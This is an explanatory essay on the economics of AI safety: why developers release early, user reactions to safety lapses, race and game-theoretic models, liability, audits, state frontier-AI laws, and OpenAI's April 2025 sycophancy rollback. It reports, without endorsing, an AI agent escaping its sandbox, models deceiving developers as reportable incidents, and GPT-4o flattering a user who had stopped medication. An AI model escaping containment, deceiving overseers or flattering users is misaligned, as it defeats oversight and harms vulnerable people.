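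DeepSeek's average monthly downloads did fall, from about 81 million in the first quarter of 2025 to under 23 million in the second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*. Tech Edition (2025) linked the decline to Chinese consumers turning to apps that suited specific needs such as office work and studying, so here too usefulness seems to explain more than safety does. Downloads can also fall because most interested people already have the app. DeepSeek still had 170 million monthly users in mainland China, more than any other AI app there.

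The nature of the faults may explain the weak reaction. A model that fails to block harmful requests mainly endangers other people. It helps a student with an essay just as well, and a user who wants forbidden information may prefer it. Unencrypted data can hurt the user, but users cannot see the problem on the screen. It is also unclear how many users heard about either problem. If most did not, their behaviour is not evidence of how they would have weighed the risk.

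OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, also spread in early 2026 despite security warnings. An agent carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, so a fault could do more direct damage to the user's files or accounts. That should make OpenClaw a better test than DeepSeek, but its use is harder to measure. People can run open-source software on their own computers, and Conversable Economist notes that web-traffic figures miss this use. Download counts would overstate use, since they include people who installed the agent, read a warning and deleted it. Some of those who kept it may also have taken precautions, such as running it on a spare machine. OpenClaw's popularity therefore shows that warnings did not stop people from trying it, but not how many kept using it or how much they relied on it.

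### The reported switch from ChatGPT to Claude

Users sometimes seem to leave in protest. In early 2026, some reportedly moved from ChatGPT to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, over the military use of AI. They objected to how a company dealt with the military, and nobody had shown that ChatGPT's answers had become less safe for them. The case still matters because these users were reacting to something that did not affect their own conversations.

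ChatGPT was already losing ground for other reasons. Visits to its website fell by 5.59% in December 2025 while visits to Google's Gemini rose by 28.38%, and Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT had recovered somewhat in January but remained below its October peak. The protest therefore doesn't explain all of ChatGPT's later losses, because some users were leaving for Gemini anyway.

Because Claude was much smaller than ChatGPT, a small loss for ChatGPT could have produced a large gain for Claude. Claude had only 2.1% of chatbot web traffic in mid-January 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site, so its traffic could have doubled if about two percentage points of the market had moved to it from ChatGPT. News coverage of the dispute may also have introduced Claude to people who had no strong views about the military, and some of them may have tried it without giving up ChatGPT.

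*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) gives a rough idea of the dispute's lasting effect. It surveyed 1,999 US users of AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58%, Gemini of 25% and Claude of 7%. But 34% had used Claude in the past month. In the Pew survey in February, about 12% of chatbot users, or 6% of US adults, used it.

Part of that difference must come from the samples. Zou recruited from Prolific, an online panel whose members may be keener on new technology. Gemini was also much more common in her survey (77% against about 49%), and nobody has linked its growth to a protest. But about 35% of users in each survey had Microsoft's Copilot, which suggests that Zou's respondents did not simply use more of everything. Claude probably did gain users in those months, but the figures cannot show how many came because of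 the military dispute.

### The most trusted assistant and the most popular one

Zou also asked people to rank the providers they trusted. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% placed Claude higher, and 66% placed it above Gemini. Yet about eight times as many people used ChatGPT as their main assistant as used Claude, so trust evidently does not determine which assistant people use most.

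Those rankings come only from people who ranked both products in a pair, which was 592 people for Claude and ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% put it in their top three, compared with 76% of its users. As with other one-off surveys, it is unclear whether using Claude increased people's trust or trust led them to use it. *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 123 Americans, has the same limitation. It found that frequent chatbot users reported more trust and less perceived risk.

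An assistant's particular strengths seem to matter more for its market share. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, not far behind ChatGPT's 39%, although few people chose it for everything. Zou measured opinions of the providers, not the safety of their systems, so the results don't show users rejecting a safer product. They suggest that a developer cannot count on a good reputation for safety to win the market.

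Zou compared users' concern about privacy with what they did to protect it. More than 80% were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Zou also counted how many of five protective tools each person used, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. With other factors held constant, people who knew the training policy used 0.34 more tools, and each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with using 0.17 more.

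Zou concludes that knowledge predicts protective action better than concern does, though this depends partly on the units. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest, a difference of four points, corresponds to .67 more tools, twice the figure for knowledge. But about 80% of users were already at 4 or 5, so in practice differences in concern could not explain much, while differences in knowledge could. Cause and effect might also run the other way, since someone who opens the settings to turn off training will learn the policy in the process.

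In a choice experiment, Zou then showed people pairs of imaginary subscription plans that differed at random in price and in three other features. A statistical model estimated how strongly each feature influenced their choices, and Zou converted this into money:

monthly value of avoiding a feature = effect of the feature on choice ÷ effect of one dollar on choice

By this measure, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24. These amounts are hypothetical, and the plans differed only in advertising and data handling. No plan gave wrong answers less often or had passed a safety test, so the experiment says nothing about what people would pay for a safer assistant. (Zou works for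 Profound, a marketing firm, so her employer has a commercial interest in how people choose assistants.)

### Experiments with safety information

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared how much safety and other ethical principles influence people's choice of AI system. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems for medicine, banking or education. Each system came with four out of eleven ethical promises, and each person made eleven choices. Privacy attracted people most, followed by fairness and transparency. Non-maleficence, which covers safety and the prevention of harm, came fifth.

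The differences were small. The researchers used a logit model, which turns each promise's coefficient *β* into a probability of choice. They set solidarity, the least popular promise, to zero. If two systems are identical except that one promises to avoid harm (*β* = .144) and the other promises solidarity, the chance that someone picks the first is

*e*^.144 ÷ (*e*^.144 + *e*^0) = 1.155 ÷ 2.155 = 54%

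The same calculation gives 56% for privacy. A promise of safety therefore moved choices only slightly away from an even split. The largest group, 47% of respondents, had no clear preference for any principle except responsibility. Carroll and colleagues call this group "ethically disengaged" and interpret the result as support for regulation, since such users leave oversight to others. It is also possible that respondents did not believe the promises or could not tell them apart. None of the promises came with a test result, and people might well doubt a company's statement that it designed its product to be harmless.

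People may respond more strongly to a guarantee. Participants in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) could bid for a label that ruled out a leak of their data. On average they bid close to the amount that made economic sense, and people who chose to use personalised AI bid more than that. This is perhaps the best evidence that users will pay for protection from a harm they cannot see. But the label removed all doubt about a leak, and the researchers acknowledge that many real labels could not. A real safety certificate would show at most that a system had passed certain tests.

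Labels that only disclose the use of AI have a different effect. Lucau and colleagues summarise 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025) in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI. Such a label does not show whether the AI is reliable, so it can discourage the use of a good system as easily as a bad one. It may also give people a reason to keep quiet about using either.

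### Seeing errors for oneself

People's reactions are clearest in experiments where they watch a system fail. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people abandoned a forecasting model after seeing it err, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. People tend to judge an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for similar mistakes, and may avoid it even when it performs better than the human. Visible errors can therefore lead people to reject the safer of two options. Other researchers have found the opposite, with people favouring an algorithm over human judgement.

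Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to errors by a generative AI tool when real money is at stake. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and earned $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A random price determined whether they got to use it, and they paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid less than the chance was worth to them.

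If the tool worked as often for participants as in the demonstrations, the chance to use it would be worth its success rate times $0.50. The last column shows this value.

| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Value at the demonstrated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People who saw more errors bid less, so demonstrated failure reduced use. But when failures rose from one in ten to five in ten, bids fell by only 22%, while the tool's value fell by 44%. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they had good reason to expect less success than in the demonstrations. Expecting to succeed 60% as often would explain the $0.27 bid by the group that saw one failure. The group that saw five failures should then have bid $0.15, but it bid $0.21. Participants seem to have reacted to the errors about half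 as strongly as the drop in value justified.

That is a much weaker reaction than abandoning a tool after a mistake. The results may differ because people in the forecasting studies could fall back on human judgement, whereas those who did without the diagram tool just kept their money. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams also made no significant difference, although Anthis and colleagues had expected simple mistakes to put people off more. The experiment covered only failures that anyone could recognise at a glance, and the researchers showed participants a summary of the error rate before the bidding.

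### Failures that users don't see

Users thus react to failures that they can see and that cost them something, though not always in proportion. Rare failures are different, because most users never meet one. Imagine a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies, and a person who asks it ten questions a day, or 3,650 a year. The chance that this person gets through the year without a dangerous answer is

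(1 − 1/10,000)^3,650 = .69

About seven in ten users would see no sign of the problem in a year. A million users would still receive about 365,000 dangerous answers between them in that time. Many of the people who received one would not recognise it, because they had asked about something they did not know.

Failures are also hard to notice when the harm comes later. If an app sends data without encryption and a criminal uses the data a year later, the victim is unlikely to trace the theft back to the app. If the harm falls on someone else, as when a system gives instructions for a crime, the user may have no bad experience.

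Users may still respond to hidden faults in some cases. The bids for the privacy label suggest that they will pay to avoid a hidden fault if somebody explains it and offers a guarantee. The reported move to Claude suggests that some will leave over an issue that does not affect them personally, at least when it is easy to understand and another chatbot can do the same work. But users can respond to a hidden fault only after someone has looked for it and published the result. Researchers did both within days of DeepSeek's rise to fame, and its apps remained near the top of the download charts.

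## Why would a careful developer still release early?

A developer that delays a release to look for hidden faults pays for work that most users will never notice, and it may lose some of those users to a rival in the meantime. It can therefore take safety seriously and still release before it has finished testing.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Economists have studied hidden quality since Akerlof (1970) described the market for used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car that looks like a good one. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half are worth $2,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, $6,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons are left for sale, and once buyers realise this they offer $2,000. The good cars leave the market even though some buyers would pay $10,000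 for one.

The buyer of a lemon finds out within a few months, but buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) drew attention to these, which economists call credence goods. For example, a driver who pays a mechanic to replace a part may never learn whether the old part was faulty. People can judge a search good before they buy it and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, once they have tried it.

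AI systems are partly credence goods, which means that users can't judge some of their qualities even after using them. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) points out that users can see a chatbot's price, speed and interface straight away, but often can't tell whether its legal or medical advice was right, even after following it. The paper cites an experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which people could still see algorithmic advice as a credence good after repeated use. Usefulness is mostly easy for users to see. A programmer knows at once that a chatbot has produced working code, but may not discover for months that the code fails in rare cases.

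A used car's quality is already fixed when it reaches the market, whereas an AI developer chooses how much to spend on making a system safe. When buyers can't judge how safe a system is, that spending brings less reward, so the harm starts before the system is released. The same applies to privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* notes that people who can't tell which company protects their data can't reward that company with their business.

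### What early users are worth

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes several advantages of being first. All three writers worked at OpenAI at the time. The first company to offer a product can win a larger share of the market, and its revenue helps it acquire scarce hardware, data and researchers before its rivals do. Users' conversations can also show a developer what people want and where the system fails. Some faults appear only when a great many people use a system, so a developer may sincerely believe that releasing early will make its product safer in the long run.

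Early users are also likely to stay. Economists call the money and effort it takes to change suppliers "switching costs", and they call it "lock-in" when these costs keep people with a product they would not choose if they were starting fresh. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may have saved conversations, tested prompts and links to other software. If moving all this is as much trouble as losing $30, and a rival is worth $2 a month more to them, switching takes 15 months to make up for the trouble, and many people won't do it.

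Lock-in has limits, though. In Zou's survey, far more people had used Claude in the past month than had made it their main assistant, so many users evidently use more than one. DeepSeek attracted tens of millions of visits within days, long after ChatGPT had become established. An early lead in consumer chatbots is probably worth something but can be lost. It may be worth more when the customers are companies that have built a system into their own software.

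### Harm to other people

A developer does not pay for all the harm that its product causes. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. Some AI systems cause mostly this kind of harm. A court that buys a biased program for predicting reoffending suffers less from its errors than the defendants, who had no say in the purchase.

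Other harms are too diffuse to hold anyone responsible for. If AI-generated text makes people trust online sources less, no single company caused the loss, and individual victims can't prove it. Even when one organisation adopts an AI system, the person who buys it, the employee who uses it and the customer harmed by its mistakes may be three different people.

### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms have built similar AI systems and must each decide whether to finish testing or release now. If both make the same choice, they split profits of 100 equally. If one releases while the other is still testing, the first takes *s* = 20 from its rival, so the profits are 70 and 30. Finishing the tests reduces the risk of a serious accident from 10% to 2%. An accident costs the firm responsible *L* = 100 in compensation, fines and lost business.

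Each payoff is the firm's profit minus the expected cost of an accident. For instance, a firm that releases alone gets 70 − (.10 × 100) = 60. The table gives one firm's payoffs, and the other firm's are the same.

| | Rival tests | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm tests** | 50 − 2 = 48 | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| **Firm releases** | 70 − 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

A firm that releases gets 60 instead of 48 if its rival tests, and 40 instead of 28 if its rival also releases. Releasing is better by 12 either way, so both firms release and get 40 each, although each would have got 48 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off.

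The advantage of 12 comes from a simple formula:

gain from releasing = *s* − (.10 − .02) × *L* = 20 − (.08 × 100) = 12

Releasing is therefore the better choice as long as *s* is greater than .08 × *L*. Testing becomes better once *L* rises above 20 ÷ .08 = 250 with *s* at 20, or once *s* falls below 8 with *L* at 100.

The firms in this example need not be careless. Suppose the managers would hate to hurt anyone and treat an accident as twice as bad as its cost to the company. With *L* at 200, releasing is still worth 4 more than waiting. They might also reason that waiting would protect few people, because users would go to the rival's untested system.

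The example also shows why outsiders have an interest in the decision. Say that an accident does 400 of harm in total, of which the firm pays 100. A firm that releases alone gains 12, but its rival loses 20 and the expected harm to everyone else rises by .08 × 300 = 24. If the firm had to pay the full 400, it would test. (The example leaves out the benefit to users of getting the system sooner, which could justify an early release if the system is useful enough and the risk is small.)

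These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real values of *s* and *L* for a chatbot. The example also assumes that firms know their own accident risk. A firm that wrongly believed its untested system was safe would have even less reason to wait.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes one 30% of the time.

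The teams also differ from ordinary businesses in how they feel about losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

safety = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

At this level, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly cancels the added risk of disaster. Here are the results of the formulas when *μ* = 1.

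| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capabilities | Chance of disaster if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In these cases, more teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely. Information does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can be careful and still win only if it is well ahead. With *e* = 1, a lead of .3 over the second team results in a safety level of .3, and a lead of .05 results in almost no safety. Public rankings of AI models might have a similar effect by showing developers how close their rivals are.

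The model has one winner who takes everything, and it leaves out users, regulators and second chances, so its percentages are not forecasts. Commercial AI releases are rarely that final, which makes the model most relevant to a developer that believes the next system could put it permanently ahead.

Askell and colleagues use a more general two-by-two table like the one above, with letters in place of numbers. They identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate, which here means developing responsibly. The second column shows where each factor appears in the example.

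| Factor | Place in the two-firm example | Change that favours testing |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Chance that the rival tests | Higher |
| Shared upside | Both test (48) | Higher |
| Low exposure | Testing alone (28) | Higher |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone (60) | Lower |
| Shared downside | Both release (40) | Lower |

Trust makes no difference in the example as it stands. If the firm believes that its rival will test with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are

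testing: 48*p* + 28(1 − *p*) = 28 + 20*p*

releasing: 60*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 20*p*

Releasing is ahead of testing by 12 whatever *p* is, so convincing a developer that its rival is careful would not be enough to make it test. One of the payoffs would have to change as well.

Askell and colleagues say they analyze pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They do not believe that companies care only about profit, but they assume it in order to examine something close to the worst case.

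### Models with users and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users and regulators. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to follow safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The paper uses evolutionary game theory, in which each player tends to copy others of its kind who are doing better, rather than working out the best strategy in advance.

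A safe system gives a user a benefit *b*, and an unsafe one gives *ε* × *b*. If *ε* is .3, an unsafe system is still worth using. If *ε* is −1, it does as much harm as a safe one does good. Adoption pays for users when

*y* + *ε*(1 − *y*) > 0

where *y* is the share of developers that follow the rules. With *ε* at −1, more than half of developers must follow them before adoption pays. With *ε* at .3, adoption pays even if none do, so users adopt the technology regardless and put no pressure on anyone to make it safer. Many everyday uses of chatbots probably belong in the second group.

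Developers follow the rules when the expected punishment exceeds the cost of compliance. In one set of simulations, compliance costs 0.5 and the punishment is 1.5, so if everybody has adopted the technology, at least a third of regulators must enforce the rules before developers have an incentive to comply. But enforcement costs money, and in the basic model regulators receive the same funding whether or not they enforce the rules. Regulators therefore always do better by not enforcing them, and developers have no reason to comply.

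Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but it can produce a cycle. Once enforcement makes developers comply, regulators have nobody left to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe development returns. In the second remedy, users adopt AI only when regulators have a good record. Regulators who neglect their job then lose their funding, and the simulations can settle on safe development with full adoption. This worked when the cost of enforcement was low (.5) but not when it was high (5).

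The second remedy requires users to base their choices on how well regulators enforce AI rules, but most users do not seem to know enough to do this. Most people in the Melbourne survey knew of no AI law or policy in their country. The model also treats trusting a system and using it as a single decision, whereas surveys find that many people use AI without trusting it. Users in the model cannot choose between competing systems, and Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully represent the race between companies. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a related model that defines trust as checking a system less often, and finds that if users stop checking altogether, companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

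In Zhang, Li and Bao's model, users choose between two companies that each offer either a low-quality or a high-quality AI system and then compete on price. The high-quality system makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more. Its maker can buy a truthful certificate, such as an independent audit, but only some users understand what it means. The others choose by price and speed.

Suppose the better system's fewer errors are worth 10 to each user, its slower speed reduces that value by 1, and it costs 4 more per user to run. After the running cost, it is worth 10 − 1 − 4 = 5 more per user than the worse system. But if only 30% of users understand the certificate, buyers on average value the better system at (.30 × 10) − 1 = 2 more, which doesn't cover the extra cost of 4. More than half of users would have to understand the certificate before the better system gained an advantage, and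 its maker would still have to recover the cost of developing and certifying it. Zhang, Li and Bao call the result a quality trap, in which both companies offer the worse system although society would be better off if one offered the better one.

In this model, companies choose how good a system to build, while in the two-firm example they choose when to release it. The reasoning carries over because testing for longer, like building a better system, burdens the company and produces a benefit few users can see. The model leaves out harm to outsiders, which would widen the gap between private and social benefit, and repeated dealings between companies and customers, which might narrow it.

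### Reasons to expect more caution

A developer may do better by coming second. Later entrants can copy the leader's research, learn from its failures and wait until the law is clearer. Askell and colleagues cite research arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If they do, *s* is small or negative, and a developer loses little or nothing by taking time to test its system. This is perhaps the most serious objection, because every version of the argument depends on *s*. The objection is weaker when the leader's users are locked in by the time the second product arrives.

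Companies also meet again. A firm that releases alone gains 12 over testing, but if its rival responds by never waiting again, both get 40 instead of 48 in every later round. If a firm values each round at *δ* times the one before, keeping to careful testing pays when

8 × *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*) ≥ 12, or *δ* ≥ .6

A firm that cares reasonably about the future would therefore test, as long as it expects its rival to do the same. AI companies release new models every few months, so they have many rounds. But this only works if each firm can see whether the other has tested properly, and testing happens in private. A firm that believes the next release will decide the whole competition also has no later rounds to worry about.

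Reputation also gives a company a reason not to hurt customers it expects to sell to for years, and an accident that makes the news could be very expensive. Zhang, Li and Bao argue that reputation is weaker for credence goods, because users who don't know they received bad advice won't complain. Reputation should therefore protect people more from dramatic failures than from errors that nobody traces back to the system.

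Business customers can judge a system's reliability better than individuals can. A bank may have staff who test a system before buying it, and large organisations often demand audits or certificates from suppliers. Because these customers are more likely to reward reliability and spend more than most individuals, a developer that depends on them has more reason to test. But a bank will mainly check for failures that could hurt the bank, and it has less reason to pay for safeguards that stop other customers from misusing the same model.

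*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* offers some evidence that ordinary users also care about hidden risks. In the experiment, 610 people could use a personalised AI shopping assistant that might leak their data to a seller's pricing algorithm. When they knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same share as when an ordinary lottery imposed the same cost. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak put more people off than the equivalent lottery did. Developers may therefore lose users when risks are vague. But the researchers told everyone about the risk, and most users of real products get no such warning.

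Companies in some other industries have avoided releasing products too early. Drug companies gain a great deal by being first to market, yet they do not compete by skipping trials. Askell and colleagues think this is most plausibly because regulation, liability and market pressure make failures expensive enough for the companies themselves. If so, a large *s* need not lead to reckless releases, but preventing them may require laws.

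Finally, the people who run AI companies care about more than profit. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company kept it. But OpenAI paused training in response to a failure it had seen, so the pause is weak evidence of how long a developer would hold back a finished product to look for faults that might not exist.

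### Making accidents cost the developer more

In the two-firm example, a policy can make testing the better choice by raising *L*, lowering *s*, or adding a penalty for skipping tests.

Liability raises *L* by making a developer pay for harm to others. In the example, if a court made the firm pay 300 of the 400 in harm, the gain from releasing would become 20 − (.08 × 300) = −4. This works even if users understand nothing about safety, which Zhang, Li and Bao consider its main advantage over certificates. They also warn that too much liability could keep useful products off the market or make systems refuse reasonable requests.

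Liability has two other weaknesses. Victims have to show which system harmed them and that its developer was responsible, which is hard when the harm is diffuse or a user misused the system. And a company cannot pay more than it has. If the firm in the example is worth only 200, no court award could raise *L* to 250 in practice. Askell and colleagues argue that companies may take catastrophes too lightly for this reason, because the damage would far exceed what they could pay.

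Recent state laws on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) do little to raise liability directly. Illinois passed the newest of them, SB 315, in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, private individuals cannot sue under the act, so injured people would have to rely on other laws. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and even a $3 million penalty is less than 1% of that.

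### Audits and incident reports

An independent audit makes it harder for a firm to skip tests unnoticed. Suppose the firm in the example faces a fine of 15 for releasing an untested system. If regulators catch half of such firms, the expected fine is 7.5, which is less than the 12 the firm gains. If an audit raises the chance of being caught to 90%, the expected fine is 13.5, and the firm does better by testing. A published audit could also lower *s* by showing customers which firm had done its tests, though only customers who read or hear about the audit would be affected.

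SB 315 is the first American law to require such audits of large frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

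The audits check whether a developer has followed the act's requirements for a safety framework, not whether its system is safe. The developer writes the framework, so it could pass by following a weak plan. The framework also concerns catastrophic risks, which the act defines as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would probably fall outside that definition. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, which may hope to be hired again. Alalawi and colleagues worried about similar self-interest among regulators.

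Mandatory incident reporting would raise *L* in a different way, by making more accidents known. Suppose an accident costs a firm 300 if people learn of it and nothing if they don't, and people learn of one accident in three. The firm then expects an accident to cost it 100. If it had to report every accident, *L* would rise to 300, which is enough to make testing the better choice. Reports could also help other developers avoid the same failure.

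California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report incidents. SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report, while the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The three laws follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

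These laws will probably raise *L* by less than in the example. In Illinois a critical safety incident must generally involve death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so most errors do not count. The state's annual public reports, which begin in 2029, will combine incidents and leave out names, so users may not learn which developer had an accident, even though regulators will know. The reporting deadline also starts only when a developer has learned enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so developers have little reason to look hard for incidents.

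### Agreements between developers

An agreement could remove *s* directly. If both firms in the example promise to finish testing and keep the promise, neither takes users from the other, and each gets 48. But each would gain 12 by breaking the promise.

A moderate penalty would help, but only if the firms also trusted each other. Suppose a firm that releases while its rival keeps the agreement loses 15, perhaps because customers and employees turn against it. Releasing alone is then worth 45 instead of 60, and testing pays when

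28 + 20*p* > 45*p* + 40(1 − *p*), or *p* > .8

The firm will keep the agreement if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. Trust, which made no difference in the original example, now decides the outcome, so inspections that let the firms check on each other could be as valuable as the penalty.

AI companies began to discuss such an agreement publicly in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting.

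On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are needed to keep cautious companies from being left behind. OpenAI also said that a pause in September, after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, had come "at a real competitive cost". In the terms of the example, OpenAI was claiming that *s* is large enough to matter. It has an interest in making that claim because shared rules would also bind its rivals.

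This is still only a proposal, and Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game. The limits would also apply to AI capability, so two companies that stayed below them could still race to release ordinary products with little testing.

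Experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation works better with outside enforcement. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes by which American companies regulate themselves, one for nuclear power plants and one for chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions. Government involvement might also help with competition law, which forbids rivals from colluding at customers' expense and could make companies wary of agreeing to delay their products.

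Any agreement to wait also has to include the companies that could take users from its members. If two developers wait and a third does not, the third can take users from both. The two must then choose again between releasing early and risking the loss of users to a rival.

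## What happened when user approval decided a ChatGPT update?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that some of its own testers had doubts about, because users in a small trial liked it. The update made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In the two-firm example, a developer releases early by skipping tests. OpenAI did run tests, but none measured flattery, and the measures of user approval wrongly indicated that the update was an improvement.

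The update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had a fault that researchers call sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects replies that users reported at the time. One user told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. It replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

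### OpenAI's checks before the release

Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, a week after the release. OpenAI chose what to include, but much of the account is unflattering to the company, which makes those parts easier to believe. The account describes four kinds of check, including A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results.

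| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on set tasks in maths, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
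| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use | The users who tried it seemed to like it |

OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy before the release. Its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching users' emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process. Even if OpenAI had tested for sycophancy, the test might not have stopped the update, because the company used its tests for some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to block launches.

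OpenAI then had to decide whether a few testers' impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

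### Approval in training and approval at launch

User approval helped make the model sycophantic and then led OpenAI to release it despite the testers' doubts.

The first happened during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. For the April update, it added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

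An invented example shows how an extra signal can do this. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank reply .8 and a flattering one .6. The signal based on users' ratings gives the frank reply .5 and the flattering one .9. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are

frank reply: .8(1 − *w*) + .5*w* = .8 − .3*w*

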